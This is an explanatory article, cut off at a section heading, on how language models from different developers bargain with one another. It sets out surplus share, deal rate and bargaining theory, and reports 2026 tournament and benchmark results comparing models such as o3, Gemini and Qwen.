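# How language models from different developers bargain with one another

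## What counts as a good result when two language models bargain?

In a negotiation between language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, one model bargains for a buyer and another for a seller. Each model receives a role, written instructions and a limit it must not cross. They exchange messages and offers until they agree, one of them walks away or the permitted rounds run out. Companies already use such programs for routine purchasing. Liang and Xu report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) that Walmart has used negotiating agents from the firm Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. A buyer and a supplier choose their software separately, so models from different developers can end up negotiating with each other. Researchers have staged thousands of these negotiations and score them with a few measures, mostly from the economics of bargaining.

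### One sale, worked through

Suppose a seller will accept 60 dollars or more for a used bicycle, and a buyer will pay up to 100. These limits are their reservation prices, and each side usually knows only its own. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than no sale, and economists call that range the zone of possible agreement. Its width, 40 dollars, is the surplus, or the total gain from the sale. The price they agree on divides the surplus between them without changing its size.

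At a price of 90 dollars, the seller gains 30 dollars and the buyer gains 10, so the seller's surplus share is 75% and the buyer's is 25%. If *s* is the seller's limit, *b* is the buyer's limit and *p* is the price, the seller's share is (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*) and the buyer's is (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*).

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 90 | 30 | 10 | Seller takes 75% of the surplus |
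| Sale at 80 | 20 | 20 | Even split |
| Sale at 105 | 45 | −5 | Loss-making deal for the buyer |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | Both lose the chance of sharing 40 |

The sale at 105 is a loss-making deal, which leaves at least one side worse off than if it had walked away. Economists call such a deal individually irrational. Some models make these deals even with their limit written in their instructions, and some tests are designed to provoke them. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament between five models that included listings where the buyer's limit was below the seller's. Any agreement on those listings hurts at least one side, so the right result is no deal. Losses are harder to spot when a contract sets more than one number. Liang and Xu had their models agree on a quantity and a total payment, so a buyer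 had to estimate how much of the stock it would sell before it could tell whether the terms lost money.

Two further measures describe how a side arrives at its price. An opening anchor is a first offer far to one's own advantage, which tends to pull the final price towards it. A seller with a limit of 60 dollars who opens at 180 has anchored at three times that limit. The concession rate is the fraction of the gap between its last offer and its limit that a side gives up in one round. If the bicycle seller asks 100 and then 90, it has given up 10 of the 40 dollars between its first price and its limit, a rate of 25%. Another cut of 10 is a rate of 33%, because only 30 dollars were left.

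### Why the share means little without the deal rate

Surplus share is defined only for deals that close, so a model that holds out for very good terms and loses most of its customers will still have a high average share. Its deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, will be low, but a model can also close every sale by giving the buyer all of the surplus.

The simplest way to account for both surplus share and deal rate is to multiply them, as Bergemann and colleagues do to rank their five models. The product is the average share of the available surplus that a model captures when failed negotiations count as zero. Suppose one model captures 80% of the surplus when it closes a deal but closes only half its negotiations, while another captures 50% and closes 95%. The first scores 40% and the second 47.5%, so the second is the better agent to hire, despite its smaller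 share of each deal.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a negotiator's performance the same way, into how often it reaches agreement and how much it extracts when it does. It separates the two because the leading models among the 13 tested closed nearly every deal that could close but differed in how much of the surplus they took, so a ranking by deal rate alone would have shown them as equals. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which models run a business and buy from suppliers, cautions against scoring only the closed deals, since that would reward an agent that took one excellent bargain and abandoned the rest. In that test, the agents with the most surplus per deal were also the ones that occasionally held out until the talks collapsed.

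The product of deal rate and surplus share makes sense only where a zone of possible agreement exists. On listings without one, any deal is a failure, so both Zhang and colleagues and Bergemann and colleagues count those cases separately. The product also treats a share of a 20-dollar surplus as equal to the same share of a 2,000-dollar one, which is fair for comparing skill but misleading for adding up money. Finally, the deal rate depends on both models, because either can walk out. A patient model's deal rate will fall when it meets an impatient one, even if the patient model never chooses to leave.

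### What theory predicts

Whether 75% is a good result for the seller depends on what two capable bargainers would have done. Most of the benchmarks come from three results in economic theory.

The oldest comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he imagined two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of what the other wants. He listed conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet, without modeling their conversation: no other outcome would leave both better off, two people in symmetric positions get symmetric results, and removing options that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the outcome. Only the outcome that maximizes the product of the two people's gains meets all of these conditions. For the bicycle, that is a price of 80 dollars, where the product is 20 × 20 = 400. At 90 dollars, it is 30 × 10 = 300. When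 the parties bargain over money, each ends up with the same profit.

Models come close to Nash's prediction when its conditions hold. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba each bargain over groceries against a copy of itself, with both limits visible to both sides. The buyer's average share of the surplus ranged from 50% to 56%. This is a favorable test of the prediction, because a model and its copy are about as equal in skill as two bargainers can be.

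Nash's solution leaves out time and turn-taking, which Rubinstein (1982) added in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. In his model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, which is worth less to them after each round of delay. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one round. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 loses 10% per round and can more easily wait than a player with a factor of 0.4, who loses 60%.

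Take a buyer at 0.4 and a seller at 0.9, the buyer proposing first. Write *x* for the share the buyer gets when it is the buyer's turn to propose, and *y* for the share the seller gets when it is the seller's. The buyer has to offer the seller just enough to make waiting pointless. By waiting a round the seller could have *y*, which is worth 0.9*y* today, so the buyer keeps *x* = 1 − 0.9*y*. The same reasoning from the seller's chair gives *y* = 1 − 0.4*x*. Solving the pair yields

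*x* = (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.64 ≈ 0.156.

The buyer gets about 16% of the surplus and the seller 84%, which puts the bicycle's price at $93.75. If the seller proposes first, it gets (1 − 0.4) / 0.64, or about 94%, and the price rises to $97.50. In general, the first proposer receives one minus the *other* side's discount factor, divided by one minus the product of the two factors. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) gives a short proof that this is the only division the players can reach if neither relies on threats it would not carry out.

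Most of the gap in this example comes from the difference in the players' impatience, and a smaller part from who proposes first. When the discount factors are equal, only the proposer's advantage remains. If both are 0.9, the proposer gets about 53% of the pie and the other player 47%. As both factors approach 1, the split approaches Nash's half and half.

Liang and Xu used this pair of numbers, 0.4 and 0.9, among their settings, and told both models both values. A round between two programs takes seconds, so a discount factor in a prompt is an instruction about how to value delay, not a measure of real impatience. Bergemann and colleagues set no discount factor. In their setup, delay does not reduce the value of a deal until the negotiation ends in the tenth round, so Rubinstein's formula gives no particular split to compare their results with.

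Both theories assume that the players know how much there is to divide. In most real haggling, and in most of the tests, the buyer's highest acceptable price and the seller's lowest are private, and then even perfect bargainers must miss some deals that would benefit both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* for one buyer and one seller whose values are drawn independently from overlapping ranges. If both are free to refuse and no outsider adds money, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

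Buyers gain by acting as if they value the item less than they do, and sellers gain by acting as if their costs were higher. Payments can make both sides honest, but the textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* shows that, in a simple case, an honest buyer and an honest seller would each have to receive the entire gain from trade, so together they would need twice the gain that the trade produces.

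Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated how much trade is lost when each side's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, say $0 to $100. Under the best possible procedure, a sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. One game that reaches this optimum has each side secretly name a price, and they trade at the average of the two if the buyer's price is higher. Rational players shade their prices by a known formula, so a seller whose limit is $50 asks about $58 and a buyer whose limit is $70 bids $55. They don't trade, although any price between $50 and $70 would have benefited both. Across all such pairs, about 44% of the worthwhile sales fall through. These are the sales with the smallest gains, so only about 16% of the total possible gain is lost.

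The meaning of a deal rate below 100% depends on the ranges from which the buyer's and seller's price limits are drawn. In the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, the two ranges overlap, and theory would expect some missed deals even with flawless play. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used ranges that never overlap. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit lay between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars and the buyer's between 2.10 and 3.00, so a price of 2.10 was always acceptable to both. Any missed deal in that study was therefore a bargaining failure. Such failures were rare, with the five models closing between 97.5% and 100% of their deals.

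These theoretical results are useful as benchmarks for how language models bargain, but they don't predict what the models will do. Under standard theory, a side that knows both limits should take most of the surplus from a side that knows only its own. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the reverse in all five models they tested. Buyers who did not know the seller's limit took between 58% and 70% of the surplus from sellers who knew both limits, and uninformed sellers did about as well. The uninformed side often opened with a price beyond what the other could accept, while the informed side made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more.

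### How researchers stage a match

A match begins with the prompt, the written instructions that each model receives. To compare models, researchers give all of them the same text apart from the role and the private limit. Bergemann and colleagues told each model its role, its limit, the formula for its gain and a description of the item, and added expert advice to open aggressively, make progressively smaller concessions and be ready to leave. Liang and Xu explained the rules and payoffs and left the models to work out a strategy. Both methods are fair to the models, but they measure slightly different things, because the first partly tests how well a model follows good advice. A bargaining profile is the typical way in which a model, or a developer's family of models, opens, concedes and divides the surplus under a particular prompt.

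In the tournament, the seller posts a price, the buyer answers, and the two alternate for at most ten rounds. Each model can reason privately before it acts. The seller has an advantage because it always names the first price, so a single match cannot separate a model's skill from the effect of its role.

Researchers can separate a model's advantage from its role's advantage with a role swap, which runs the same pair again with buyer and seller exchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A takes 65% of the surplus when it sells to model B, and B takes 55% when it sells to A. Sellers average 60%, so selling appears to add 10 points to an even split. A does 5 points better than that average as seller, and B does 5 points worse. The first run alone would have suggested a 15-point advantage for A, three times the 5 points that remain after accounting for role.

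Researchers can also pair a model with a copy of itself (self-play) or with a different model (cross-play). Liang and Xu point out that the two measure different things. Self-play shows how the surplus divides when both sides have the same habits, and so how those habits interact with the two roles. Cross-play shows which habits secure the larger share when the two sides bargain differently. A 50–50 split in self-play is therefore no evidence that a model bargains gently. A model that opens with extreme demands may split the surplus evenly with its copy, because their demands offset each other, and still take far more than half from a milder opponent.

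A round-robin tournament runs every possible pairing. Bergemann and colleagues had each of five models play buyer and seller against all five, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 product listings, so no model got an easier set of items than its rivals. Of these listings, 400 had a zone of possible agreement and 200 did not, and the tournament came to 15,000 negotiations in all. Liang and Xu instead compared capability tiers, meaning a model's rank within its developer's range. They took a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of three developers, played each of the nine against itself, and then played the flagships against one another in both roles. They ran each setting 15 times because a model's replies vary by chance.

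Zhang and colleagues object to testing language models against each other. A poor score may reflect a weak negotiator or an unusually stubborn opponent, and nobody can look inside the opponent to find out which. They instead put each model through the same 1,800 episodes against a programmed counterpart whose limit, urgency and style the testers know exactly. This is a better way to diagnose one model's faults, but it can't show what happens when two developers' models bargain with each other. The objection does establish that a tournament score depends on which other models take part, since replacing a tough contestant with one that concedes easily will raise the others' averages.

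### Is a price in a chat an offer?

Computing each party's share of the surplus requires knowing what they agreed, which is surprisingly hard to determine in free conversation. Suppose a seller writes that similar bicycles go for 85 nearby and that it might manage 90 with the lock included. The message contains two prices but possibly no offer, since 85 describes the market and 90 could be either a binding proposal or a way to gauge the buyer's interest. Bergemann and colleagues call this the measurement problem. A human reader could sort out a few dozen such transcripts, but hardly 15,000, and every figure for surplus shares and concession rates depends on the sorting.

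Their remedy is to separate offers from the conversation. The models act through tool calls, which are short commands in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out. One command makes an offer at a stated price, another accepts or rejects the opponent's offer, and a third quits. Messages go through a separate command, so a model can flatter, plead or bluff without committing to anything. The software can then calculate each concession and the final split from an exact list of offers and replies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues achieved the same separation with a form in which every reply has separate fields for the message, the action and the price.

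The gain that Bergemann and colleagues calculate is precise but slightly unrealistic. It depends on the price alone, although their prompt encourages models to explore bonuses and bundles. A seller that includes the lock to hold the price at 90 would therefore appear to be a tougher bargainer than it was.

Liang and Xu chose the other remedy: they let the models talk and recovered the terms afterwards. Acceptance still had its own field, so it was clear whether a deal had closed. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, extracted the quantity and payment from the conversation, and the software checked that both were present, positive and finite. If the extraction failed, a fixed rule selected the most recent formal proposal that passed the same checks.

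A model can make mistakes when extracting terms from transcripts, so Liang and Xu had a model from another developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, extract the terms again for 300 negotiations. The two sets of extractions always matched on whether there was a deal. In the 276 deals that both confirmed, the quantities were always within half a unit of each other, and the payments matched in all but one, where a bargainer had entered a price per unit in the field for the total. A search of the full set found four contracts with that error. Correcting them changed the overall surplus shares by at most 0.2 percentage points.

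## Which model came out ahead when five leading models haggled over prices?

OpenAI's o3 won the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues reported in April 2026, both as buyer and as seller. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro came second in both roles. The other three models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's cheaper Gemini-2.5-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Their order depended on whether they were buying or selling. All five models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so how o3 won matters more today than its rank. o3 took the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals, and some of its opponents agreed to prices that lost them money.

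### What they haggled over

The goods were consumer items from a catalog of 2,332 listings, 1,402 from the classified-ads site Craigslist and 930 from Amazon price records. Both sides saw a description and could look up the item's highest and lowest past prices, which were $429.99 and $365.49 for a Dyson hair dryer. Craigslist items have only an asking price, so that price was used as the high and half of it as the low.

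The software then drew each side's reservation price at random. The seller's limit fell between 60% and 90% of the lowest past price. The buyer's range was much wider, from 40% of the lowest past price to slightly above the highest. For the hair dryer, the seller's limit could be anywhere from $219 to $329 and the buyer's from $146 to $436. A pair might therefore have a wide range of prices that both could accept, or none, and neither side knew which.

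In the paper's invented example of a match, a seller with a limit of $900 asks $1,400 for a used laptop. The buyer, whose limit is $1,200, complains about the price and bids $950. The seller comes down to $1,150, the buyer goes up to $1,050, and the seller accepts, which leaves each side $150 better off. Few of the real matches split the surplus this evenly. Sellers took about 63% of it on average across all the pairings.

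### The results

The table covers the 400 listings on which a deal could benefit both sides. Each figure is an average over the same five opponents, including a copy of the model itself. The score is the surplus share multiplied by the deal rate.

| Model | Buyer's share | Buyer's deal rate | Buyer's score | Seller's share | Seller's deal rate | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
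| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 92.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 54.7% |

If every listing had $100 to share between buyer and seller, someone using o3 for a hundred purchases would have gained about $4,630, compared with $2,100 for someone using Flash. Over a hundred sales, a seller using o3 would have gained $7,360, and one using DeepSeek $4,570.

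These averages do not depend on one unusual pairing. The next table gives the buyer's share in all 25 pairings, and the seller gets the rest.

| Buyer | from o3 | from Gemini-2.5-Pro | from GPT-4.1 | from Gemini-2.5-Flash | from DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3% | 33.4% | 55.5% | 53.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.8% | 36.6% | 49.9% | 50.6% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5% | 26.5% | 40.4% | 37.3% | 48.5% |
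| GPT-4.1 | 19.6% | 23.4% | 38.9% | 41.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 11.6% | 16.8% | 26.8% | 29.8% | 36.5% |

Every buyer did worst against o3 and best against DeepSeek, and every seller did best against Flash. Buyers took more than half of the surplus in only five pairings, and the buyer in each was o3 or Gemini-2.5-Pro. Those two models were closely matched. o3 took 71.2% of the surplus when it sold to Gemini-2.5-Pro and 33.4% when it bought from it, an average of 52.3%.

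The buyer's share ranged from 11.6%, when Flash bought from o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek. Bergemann and colleagues cite this gap of 50 percentage points as evidence that the choice of model matters as much as the choice of role. The gap somewhat overstates the effect of model choice, because it changes the buyer and the seller at once. With the seller held fixed, switching from the worst buyer to the best adds 20 to 29 points, depending on the seller, or about half as much. Their conclusion still holds, because the difference between roles is similar: the average model took 37% as buyer and 63% as seller, a difference of 26 points.

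### Why taking more did not cost deals

The buyers ranked in the same order by surplus share and by deal rate, although one might expect a bargainer who demands more to lose more deals. Flash, which took the smallest share, also missed about 272 of its 2,000 worthwhile purchases, while o3 missed about 40.

The paper explains the sellers' side of this with price discrimination, the practice of charging each buyer close to the most that buyer will pay. A shop with one fixed price can't do this, but a seller who haggles can start high and come down until the buyer agrees. Suppose the bicycle seller with a limit of $60 asks $180, then $140, then $115, then $95. A buyer who accepts the first price within its limit will pay $140 if that limit is $150, and $95 if it is $100. The seller makes both sales and captures most of the surplus in each. It loses nothing by starting high as long as it keeps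 lowering the price and the buyer keeps talking. The tournament's rules also favored this method because they didn't penalize delay until the tenth round.

As a seller, o3 behaved much like this. It opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then conceded faster than any of them. Different buyers paid very different prices for the same goods. o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Flash but only 67.7% from another copy of itself.

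A buyer protects itself by hiding how much it would pay. Flash revealed this by raising its bids quickly, and its negotiations as a buyer were also the shortest on average. Bergemann and colleagues link this behavior to both its poor prices and its missed deals, and they warn designers against giving a purchasing agent "helpful and agreeable" defaults. As a seller, however, Flash did about as well as GPT-4.1.

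This explanation fits the data, but the tournament doesn't test it. The five models differ in many ways besides their opening prices, and the authors did not make o3 open lower to see whether its results got worse. o3 is also the only one they label a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers, and that might explain its success just as well. Work by Green and Plunkett, which Bergemann and colleagues cite, gives the explanation some outside support. Green and Plunkett trained neural networks on records of eBay haggling, and the networks outperformed human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer.

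Gemini-2.5-Pro took nearly as much as o3 when selling, although its opening prices were no higher than those of the weaker sellers. It conceded slowly instead. Its deal rate, 91.7%, was the lowest of any seller, so holding out probably lost it some sales. The loss was small, though, since its deal rate would have had to fall to about 76% before its score dropped to GPT-4.1's.

### The seller's head start

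The seller named the first price in every match, and Bergemann and colleagues think this is why sellers got the larger share. The price histories may have helped sellers too. The seller's limit was always at least 10% below the lowest past price, so the seller could make a profit at any past price. Suppose the hair dryer's seller has a limit of $274 and its buyer a limit of $400. An even split would be $337, well below every past price. A buyer who sees the record low of $365 as a bargain and pays it gives the seller about 72% of the surplus. Letting the buyer open in half of the matches would have separated the two effects.

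The paper uses self-play to isolate the seller's built-in advantage. When DeepSeek played itself, the buyer took 48.5% and the seller 51.5%. When o3 played itself, the split was 32.3% to 67.7%. The paper concludes that the seller's advantage is small to begin with and that o3's aggressive selling magnifies it.

The other three self-play results make that harder to accept. GPT-4.1's copies split the surplus 38.9% to 61.1% and Gemini-2.5-Pro's 36.6% to 63.4%, both in the seller's favor. Flash's split was the most lopsided, at 29.8% to 70.2%, because its copy was a weak buyer; Flash was no better than average as a seller. A model can be better at one role than the other, and self-play doesn't remove that difference. Across the five models, the seller's share ranged from 1.5 to 20 points above an even split, so the results don't give a single figure for the advantage of being the seller.

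### Deals that nobody should have made

Each pair of models also negotiated over the 200 listings for which no price was within both models' limits. The prompt prohibited loss-making deals and instructed each model to recall its limit and calculate its gain before every decision.

The models mostly obeyed. The published rates work out to 63 accepted losses across 5,000 of these negotiations, 55 by sellers and eight by buyers. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that models generally struggle with the seller's role when no good deal exists.

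Sorting the sellers' losses by opponent points to a narrower cause. In 50 of the 55 cases, the buyer was o3.

| Seller facing o3 | Losses accepted in 200 negotiations | Rate | Losses against the other four buyers (800 negotiations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 11.5% | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19 | 9.5% | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7 | 3.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0.5% | 5 |
| o3 | 0 | 0.0% | 0 |

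GPT-4.1, Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro never sold at a loss to any model except o3. GPT-4.1 made no such sales in 800 negotiations with the four models other than o3, but it sold at a loss in roughly one in nine negotiations with o3. A company that tested it as a seller against only those four models would have missed the problem. As a buyer, o3 broke its own limit only once in 1,000 negotiations.

According to Bergemann and colleagues, o3 pressured the weaker sellers into bad deals while the stronger ones resisted. DeepSeek doesn't fit that account, because it got the worst prices of any seller in the tournament but gave in to o3 only once. Getting a good price and refusing a bad one look like separate skills. The researchers infer the pressure from the pattern of losses and do not trace it through the messages, so it remains unclear how o3 brought the weaker sellers below their limits. Their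 prompt did recommend pressure tactics, but it gave all five models the same advice.

The difference between GPT-4.1's 23 losses and Flash's 19 could be chance, so the tournament doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is more vulnerable. DeepSeek had only one loss, too few for chance to explain its difference from either model. On listings where a good deal was possible, every model accepted a loss in fewer than 1% of its negotiations.

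### Cheap items and expensive ones

Bergemann and colleagues also sorted the listings into five price tiers, using each model's own limit, to see whether the models bargain equally well at every price. As a buyer, o3 took between 44% and 50% of the surplus in every tier, and Gemini-2.5-Pro took between 42% and 48%. Flash took 17% in the cheapest tier and 30% in the most expensive. Its deal rate ranged from 80% to 90%, while o3's stayed between 97% and 99%.

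The paper's explanation is that expensive items usually have more surplus to share, so mistakes matter less. A buyer who pays $10 more than necessary loses half of a $20 surplus but only a twentieth of a $200 one. On this view, strong models scale their offers to the value of the item, while weak ones bargain adequately only when the surplus is large.

Steadiness across price tiers matches bargaining strength for the best and worst buyers but less well for the models in between. DeepSeek was a mediocre buyer but almost as steady as o3, with a gap of 6.4 points between its best and worst tiers against o3's 6.1. Among sellers, GPT-4.1 was the steadiest, with a gap of 3.8 points, although it took far less of the surplus than o3 or Gemini-2.5-Pro. DeepSeek was the least steady seller, and it did worse as items became more expensive, falling from 55% in the cheapest tier to 45% in the top one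 despite the wider margin. Steadiness across prices is useful to know about an agent, but not a reliable sign of bargaining strength.

### How far the ranking reaches

The tournament is older than recent publicity suggests. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), published on December 5, relays a Yale University announcement of a "new" analysis of which AI system comes out ahead when two of them bargain. It doesn't name the models or the winner, but the study is almost certainly this one, because the numbers of negotiations and models match and Bergemann and colleagues issued their paper through Yale's Cowles Foundation. The announcement adds no findings or newer models.

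The five models came from only three developers, with one from DeepSeek and two from each of the others. That is too few to say much about developers rather than individual models, and Anthropic, Alibaba and others were not represented. Each negotiation was over a single price for a consumer item, and each pairing negotiated each listing once.

The biggest limitation is the shared prompt, because its expert advice comes close to describing what the researchers measured as good play. o3 may have won partly because it was best at carrying out the strategy it was given, and the tournament did not test how it would have bargained without one.

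## Does the developer predict the split better than the model's capability?

Liang and Xu concluded in July 2026 that a model's developer predicts who gets the larger share of a deal better than the model's capability does. They studied 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Their data only partly support this conclusion. Alibaba's models divided the surplus differently from the others in every version of the experiment that included all three developers. The difference between OpenAI's and Google's models was less consistent, and it reversed when the models could exchange only numbers.

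### The game

The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it to shoppers for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer orders before it knows how many shoppers will come, and unsold units are worth nothing. Demand averages 80 units for half the buyers and 40 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 10. The buyer knows which kind it is, while the seller knows only that both are equally likely.

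The quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment determines how the buyer and seller split it. Because the resale price is twice the cost, an extra unit is worth making as long as the buyer has at least an even chance of selling it. The best order is the average demand, which is 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand buyer. An order of 80 brings a high-demand buyer about $4,561 in expected revenue and costs the seller $2,400, leaving a surplus of $2,161. A payment of $3,480 would split that evenly. An order of 60 units would reduce the surplus to about $1,795. For a low-demand buyer, the largest possible surplus is $961.

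A negotiation runs as follows:

1. One side proposes a quantity and a payment, with a short message.
2. The other side accepts or rejects.
3. After a rejection, the side that rejected makes the next proposal.
4. If ten rounds pass without a deal, both sides get nothing.

Each model also writes private reasoning that its opponent never sees. Liang and Xu varied the buyer's demand, which side proposed first and the discount factors. The buyer's and seller's factors were, respectively, 0.9 and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, or 0.9 and 0.4. They ran each of the 16 conditions 15 times, which gave 240 negotiations for every model or pairing in the main experiments.

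Private knowledge of demand can give a high-demand buyer a reason to pose as a low-demand one. If it orders only 40 units, it will sell nearly all of them, so it earns about $239 more from the same contract than a real low-demand buyer would. But it gives up its share of the larger surplus. Suppose the buyer proposes first and has a discount factor of 0.4, while the seller's is 0.9. Rubinstein's formula then gives the buyer about 16% of the surplus. An honest high-demand buyer gets $338, and one that poses successfully gets $390. If both discount factors are 0.9, the honest buyer gets $1,137 and the posing buyer gets only $745.

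Liang and Xu judged the models' play against a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs correctly after every offer. Feng, Lai and Lu had solved the game in 2015 for negotiations in which the seller makes the first offer, and Liang and Xu solved it for those in which the buyer does. When a high-demand buyer would gain by posing as a low-demand one, a real low-demand buyer can show that its demand is low by ordering slightly less than 40 units, because a high-demand buyer would gain nothing by placing the same order. Rational players would settle after 1.25 rounds on average.

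In self-play, the models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and realized 95.4% of the possible surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. A language model that classified the buyers' turns found high-demand buyers posing in 13.8% of their turns and low-demand buyers in 1.3%. However, high-demand buyers posed least often, in 9.2% of turns, when their discount factor was 0.4 and posing would have benefited them. They posed most often, in 17.8% of turns, when both discount factors were 0.9.

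### Three developers, three splits

In self-play, the buyer's average share depended heavily on the developer.

| Developer | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 37.9% | GPT-5-mini: 41.9% | GPT-4o-mini: 39.8% | 39.9% |
| Google | Gemini-3-Pro: 53.9% | Gemini-3-Flash: 51.4% | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 44.3% | 49.9% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91.4% | Qwen3-32B: 66.8% | Qwen2.5-14B: 52.7% | 70.3% |

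The averages for the three tiers are closer together, at 61% for flagships, 53% for mid-tier models and 46% for baselines. In a standard breakdown of the variation among these nine figures, the developer accounts for about 64% and the tier for 16%. This is the best evidence that the developer predicts the split better than the model's capability does.

Some developers' models differ from one another much more than others' do, though. OpenAI's three models lie within 4 points of one another and Google's within 10, but Alibaba's span 39 points, which is more than the 30 points between the OpenAI and Alibaba averages. Qwen2.5-14B, at 52.7%, would fit among Google's models. Someone who knew only that a model came from Alibaba could predict that buyers would get more than half, but not whether they would get 53% or 91%.

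### The flagships against one another

Liang and Xu ran 1,440 negotiations between the three flagships, and all of them ended in a deal. The table gives the buyer's share for each pairing, with self-play results for comparison. All three models have since been replaced, so the ranking describes an earlier generation.

| Buyer | from GPT-5.2 | from Gemini-3-Pro | from Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
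| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

When two models swapped roles, the buyer's share of the surplus changed by 7 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, 11 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, and 18 for Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. Averaged over the two roles, Gemini-3-Pro took 58.9% of the surplus against Qwen3-Max and 55.7% against GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 took 53.7% against Qwen3-Max.

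Liang and Xu average each flagship's results against the other two. Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, GPT-5.2 took 54.7% and 43.3%, and Qwen3-Max took 60.2% and 27.3%. Gemini-3-Pro therefore looks like the strongest buyer, and Qwen3-Max's result as a seller is by far the worst.

That last comparison understates Qwen3-Max's performance as a buyer, because the three models did not buy from the same sellers. Gemini-3-Pro's average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the softest seller, while Qwen3-Max's own average does not. With the seller held fixed, Qwen3-Max was also the firmest buyer, getting the largest share from all three sellers. Its 5-point lead over Gemini-3-Pro when buying from GPT-5.2 could be chance, but its leads with the other two sellers are 7 and 12 points.

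### Why self-play misleads

When Qwen3-Max plays itself, its firmness as a buyer and its softness as a seller both raise the buyer's share. Buyers averaged a 61% share across the whole table. Qwen3-Max took about 10 points more than that as a buyer and gave away about 18 points more than average as a seller. Adding both to 61% gives 89%, close to the buyer's share of 91.4% in self-play.

The same calculation works for the other flagships. GPT-5.2 took about 12 points less than average as a buyer and gave away 10 points less as a seller. Both differences favor the seller, so its self-play split is lopsided the other way. Gemini-3-Pro was a slightly better buyer than average and a firm seller, and these roughly cancel out. Its 53.9% in self-play did not indicate that it would beat both of the others.

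Self-play can mislead in other games too. *SocialGym* (2026) tested models in Werewolf, a party game in which a few secret "werewolves" try to avoid detection by the rest of the group. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as a werewolf against other models but only 37% against copies of itself. A low self-play score like this can mean the model is also good at catching werewolves.

A model scores about the same selling to itself as to another buyer when the two buyers are equally tough. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 as a seller against itself and 0.513 against another buyer, and a model named Terra scored 0.503 and 0.504. A company can't know in advance whether opponents will be equally tough, so it has to test an agent against the models it expects to meet.

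### What capability did within one family

To isolate the effect of capability, Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, a smaller, cheaper model from the same developer. GPT-5.2 took 52.3% of the surplus as a buyer and 64.8% as a seller, an average of 58.6%. Its advantage over GPT-5-mini was about the same as Gemini-3-Pro's over Qwen3-Max.

GPT-5.2 earned $931 per deal as the seller and $824 as the buyer, compared with $680 and $562 for GPT-5-mini. It also bargained longer, taking 2.46 rounds to close a sale instead of 2.03. This advantage did not appear in self-play, where GPT-5-mini's buyers did slightly better than GPT-5.2's because they faced weaker sellers.

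This is the only pairing of different tiers in the study, so it can't establish that the stronger model wins within every family. A separate test suggests that GPT-5.2's edge did not come from extra reasoning. When Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 against itself at low, medium and high reasoning effort, more effort shortened the negotiations, but the buyer's share stayed between 36.5% and 41.4%, and the differences could have been due to chance.

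### Patience moved the split further

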